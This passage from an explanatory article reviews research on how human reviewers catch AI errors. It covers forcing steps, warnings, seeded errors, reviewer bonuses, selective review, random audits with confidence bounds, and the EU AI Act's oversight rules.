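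Over all the meals, the forcing steps made no real difference to accuracy. People did much better with them when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The figures imply they were right about 67% of the time in those cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. At those rates, a forcing step raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the step would lower accuracy by nearly four percentage points. The loss on correct suggestions could be due to chance, but an employer with a good AI should test for it.

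Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The steps did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca's group also found that such people benefited less on average.

Requiring professionals to record their own findings before seeing the AI's may lead them to ignore the AI. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's results immediately, and others had to record their own findings first. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed an answer when the AI disagreed.

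The AI was more accurate than these radiologists, so they rejected some good advice when they stuck to their first answers. But the radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately did only slightly better, because they also followed its mistakes. Answering first did not take longer, so this change should add little or no time to similar work.

In an experiment with software marks on mammograms, people missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start (Kunar and Watson, 2023, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*). PRAIM's alert also appeared after the search.

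Judging first takes much more work for long pieces of text or code, because the reviewer would have to write their own version. They could instead answer the main question, or list the facts they expect to find, before reading the AI's work. That would give them something to compare the AI's work with, but these experiments did not test this approach.

### Warnings and explanations

A warning is easy to add, so even a small benefit could justify it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells. They told some participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. These statements mean the same thing, but participants who were told the error rate followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions.

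A general warning about errors and bias also gave some protection, but in the third experiment, people who were warned and had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. The task was easy to do unaided, so participants had little to gain from the AI and could have recognised its mistakes.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, an earlier study by the same researchers, found that people kept making an AI's systematic errors after they stopped using it. A reviewer who learns an AI's errors this way will become worse at noticing them. In the newer experiments, warnings also reduced this carryover of errors.

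Kunar and Watson tested warnings on people with no medical training, who searched mammograms for cancers that the researchers had added. The software marked 60% of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for another 20%, and marked nothing for the rest. A mild warning that the marks could lead people to miss cancers had no effect.

A much stronger warning told people that the marks were often wrong and that they should ignore them. When half of the images contained a cancer, people who received it missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms about wrongly marked healthy images. When only 10% contained a cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses. It did not help people find unmarked cancers at either rate.

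The comparison probably overstates the warning's benefit. Kunar and Watson told the other group that the marks were accurate and asked them to use them, which may account for some of the difference. The result at 10% prevalence is more relevant to real screening, where cancer is even rarer.

A more basic problem with warnings is that accurate ones hardly encourage careful checking when the AI is good. Reviewers who are told that an AI is wrong 1% of the time also learn that it is right 99% of the time. Telling them that it is often wrong would be false, and if they believed it, they would overturn more correct outputs.

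Explanations might seem more useful because they apply to the case at hand. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to rate 15 mammograms, scoring each breast separately. The researchers had made up the AI's suggestions, and 8 of the 30 were wrong. Radiologists chose the right score 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

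Some of the radiologists could open a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing the areas that had supposedly led to the AI's suggestion. Some could also see a chart of the features behind the suggestion. Others watched a video about AI's strengths, its weaknesses or both. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference. With only about 13 radiologists in each of seven groups, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not one large enough to close a gap of 50 points.

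*AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. So a quotation with a link to the exact passage should help a reviewer more than a paragraph on why the AI reached its conclusion. A heatmap on a medical scan makes only part of the check easier, because it shows the radiologist where to look but not whether the spot is dangerous.

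The form of the advice may also affect whether reviewers catch errors. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. A biased AI that recommended an action led them to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions remained unbiased, as they were without the AI. However, people may also find it easier to ignore good advice in this form.

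### Seeded errors

Employers can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. Airports similarly insert false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tell screeners whether they spotted them. Seeding lets an employer measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, gives reviewers feedback on mistakes they would otherwise never have heard about, and makes errors more common in the cases they review.

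Suppose an employer adds 100 seeded errors to 10,000 AI outputs. The reviewer corrects 60 of them, along with 60 real errors. If real errors are as easy to catch as seeded ones, there were about 100 real errors and 40 remain. With only 100 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%, so between about 27 and 60 real errors could remain.

The larger uncertainty is whether the seeded errors resemble real ones. If the AI's mistakes are subtler and the reviewer catches only 30% of them, 140 remain instead of 40. An employer can reduce this problem by seeding errors that the AI has made before, but it will still have no examples of the errors that everyone has missed.

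Seeding can also counteract the prevalence effect. Suppose it raises the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 5%. In the signal detection model, a reviewer with a *d*′ of 2 who tries to make as few mistakes as possible would then catch 32 of 100 real errors instead of 10, but would also object to about 67 correct outputs instead of 5. If each of those mistaken objections spoiled an output, seeding would make the final work worse unless a missed error did nearly three times as much harm as a spoiled output. Someone should therefore check objections before changing the outputs.

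Wolfe's bursts of frequent targets with feedback work in much the same way. An employer can run them as separate practice sessions, which keeps false cases out of the real work. However, reviewers know they are practising, so their scores may not show how carefully they check on an ordinary day.

Reviewers also spend time correcting seeded errors, and the employer has to remove any that they miss. For an AI agent that runs commands, a seeded dangerous request must do no damage if the user approves it, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

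### Paying reviewers to find seeded errors

To avoid the rising cost of paying for accuracy, Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for each seeded error that the reviewer corrects. In their model, the reviewer's best level of effort *e* satisfies

*ρ* × *μ*(*b*) × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

Here *ρ* is the share of outputs with a seeded error, *b* is the bonus, and *μ*(*b*) is what the bonus is worth to the reviewer. At effort *e*, *q*(*e*) is the chance of catching an error and *c*(*e*) is the burden on the reviewer, while *q*′(*e*) and *c*′(*e*) are the rates at which these rise with effort. The left side is the expected gain from a little more effort, and the right side is the added burden. Neither side includes the AI's own error rate, so the bonus can stay the same as the AI improves.

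In the earlier example, checking an output cost the reviewer $5 of effort and caught 80% of errors. If 2% of outputs contain a seeded error, a bonus of just over $312.50 for each seeded error caught is enough to make checking worthwhile, and these bonuses cost the employer about $5 per output on average. Without seeding, the minimum reward for each real error caught was $6,250 when the AI's error rate was 0.1%.

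Seeding keeps reviewers checking carefully, but it doesn't make real errors easier to find. At that error rate, the employer still pays roughly $6,250 for each real error caught.

Yin's group has tested the scheme only on simulated workers. The model assumes that reviewers decide how hard to work before they know which outputs contain seeded errors. If real reviewers learned to recognise seeded errors, they could collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. The model also leaves out mistaken corrections. A reviewer who is paid for every seeded error they catch has a reason to object whenever in doubt, so the employer would probably need to penalise reviewers for spoiling correct outputs.

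### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

In selective review, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people review the rest. The Spanish screening study did this by leaving low-risk mammograms to the software. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a method for choosing which cases to automate.

The method applies to yes-or-no questions. Let *x* be the AI's estimate of the probability that the answer is yes, adjusted so that the answer is yes in a share *x* of cases with that estimate. If the AI decides alone, it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be how often people are right when they see that estimate. The AI should decide when its accuracy is higher than *V*(*x*), and people should decide otherwise.

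The estimate of *V*(*x*) comes from an experiment in which 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could look things up online and had estimates of the probability that each statement was true from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment clearly helped. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI.

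A second experiment with 2,000 people tested the resulting policy. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, people alone 68.9%, and people who saw the AI's estimate for every statement 72.3%. Selective review reached 74.9%, and 74.7% when people did not see the AI's estimate for the uncertain statements, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing up the work.

People lost accuracy when the AI was confident mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1 points. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, but this reduced accuracy only slightly.

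In an earlier experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, professional radiologists instead gave their own evidence about 87% of the weight it deserved and the AI's only 26%. With those weights, a radiologist with no opinion of their own would treat an AI estimate of 90% as about 64%. Withholding the AI's estimate improved accuracy in some cases. These radiologists might benefit from seeing the AI's track record, whereas the amateur fact-checkers would probably learn more from seeing their own.

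Agarwal's group then calculated what would happen with a better AI. They replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026 that could search the web, and assumed that people would respond to a given estimate as they had before.

| AI | AI alone | People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | Selective review | Share of statements that people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
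| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

Having people decide everything was slightly more accurate than the older model alone, but it would lower accuracy by more than three points with the newer model. Selective review avoids that loss, though its advantage over the AI alone almost disappears with the newer model.

This is a prediction, since nobody reviewed the newer model's estimates. People might trust a famous new model more, or find its remaining errors harder to spot. The researchers also checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that 12 were statements with a wrong or ambiguous label in the answer key. The AI may therefore be more accurate than the table shows, in which case people could add even less.

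The policy also treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital that considers a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm would send reviewers many more of the cases the AI rates as probably healthy.

### Auditing the cases that nobody reviews

Under selective review, nobody sees the errors that the AI makes confidently. In the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, people would be right about two thirds of the time on the statements they reviewed, so roughly two thirds of the remaining errors would be in statements they never saw. Confidence scores can also become misleading when the cases change, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner. An employer can detect this only by having people check a random sample of the automated cases.

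Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of drawing 300 correct outputs would be (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the employer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when an audit finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is three divided by the sample size.

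Even with a bound of 1%, 10,000 automated outputs could contain 100 errors. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditors would have to check about 3,000 outputs without finding an error. If they found one error among 300, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

All of these figures assume that auditors miss nothing. If they catch only a share *c* of errors, the calculation limits *p* × *c* instead of *p*, and the employer has to divide the bound by *c*:

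| Auditors' catch rate | Upper bound after 300 outputs with no errors found | Clean sample needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 375 |
| 40% | 2.5% | 750 |
| 14% | 7.1% | 2,140 |

The last row uses roughly the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Auditors with that catch rate could review 300 outputs and find no faults even if 7% were faulty.

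Like other reviewers, auditors have trouble catching rare errors because nearly everything they check is correct. But they check far fewer outputs, so an employer can give them more time, have them judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, and assign two people to each case. It can also seed errors into the audit to measure the auditors' catch rate, *c*. An audit that finds no real errors is much stronger evidence that the outputs are correct if the auditors caught 80% of the seeded errors than if their catch rate is unknown.

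An AI with a low overall error rate can still be dangerously unreliable on one group of cases. If 2% of cases involve children and the AI gets half of those wrong, these errors add only 1 percentage point to its overall error rate. A random sample of 300 cases would include only about six involving children. An employer that knows which groups matter most should sample each one separately.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

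Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. These duties have been delayed until December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in products already subject to other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

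Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own. The videos about AI's weaknesses did not measurably help radiologists, and the doctors in Qazi's study still followed flawed advice after 20 hours of training. Vicente and Matute's warnings did help, but people would have made fewer errors without the AI. Providers could follow the evidence by reporting error rates instead of success rates and making outputs quick to verify.

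The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. This duty also starts in December 2027. EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate, although these are some of the most likely uses.

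Separate verification is sensible because the evidence on double reading suggests that people hold back useful objections when they know a colleague's verdict. Requiring both people to confirm a match before acting on it also makes sense when the main danger is accusing the wrong person. Suppose each verifier would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. Both would confirm 9% of them if their mistakes were unrelated, but about 20% if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5. Some correlation is likely because both people compare the same two faces and know that the system proposed a match.

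Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. Vicente and Matute note more broadly that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision. An organisation could give its overseers training and a stop button without learning whether they notice mistakes. It could find out by using seeded errors and random audits, which the Act allows.

Selective review may conflict with a different law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Since 2018, it has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer could breach that rule by letting an AI reject job applicants without human review whenever the AI's confidence score was high, even if audits showed that the AI made fewer mistakes than the employer's recruiters.
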